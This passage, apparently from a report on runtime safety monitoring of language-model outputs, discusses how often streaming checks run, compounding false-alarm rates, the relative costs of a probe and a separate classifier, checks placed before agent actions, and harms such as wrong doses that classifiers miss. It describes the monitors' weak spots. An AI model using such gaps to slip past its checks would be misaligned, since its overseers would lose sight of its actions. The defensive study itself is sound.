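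Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. A 1,000-token response checked every 25 tokens is checked 40 times. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the program would wrongly stop 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9% of harmless responses. The real rate would be lower because errors on the same response are rarely independent, but some classifiers raise many false alarms. In the tests with Gemma-2-9B, Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% of the responses to MMLU's general-knowledge questions and 6.7% of those to HumanEval's programming tasks. Granite Guardian flagged 3.1% of the MMLU responses and none of the HumanEval responses.

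The probe needs much less time and memory than a separate classifier. For a 10,000-token response, one check by a separate classifier of eight billion parameters took almost 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of memory. The probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes, because it reuses computations the main model has already done. With a check every 100 tokens, the probe would add about 2.5 seconds over the whole response. The classifier would need about 25 seconds if it rereads everything at each check and its time grows in proportion to the text. A classifier that stored its earlier computations would have to read only the new tokens, though it would still need the memory.

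For agents that use software tools, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest a check immediately before each action. A check may be most valuable there because a program can delete a bad sentence but often can't undo an action.

A classifier that reads the whole response may still miss some kinds of harm. A wrong dose in a health answer looks much like a right one, so a program would have to check the number against a reliable source.
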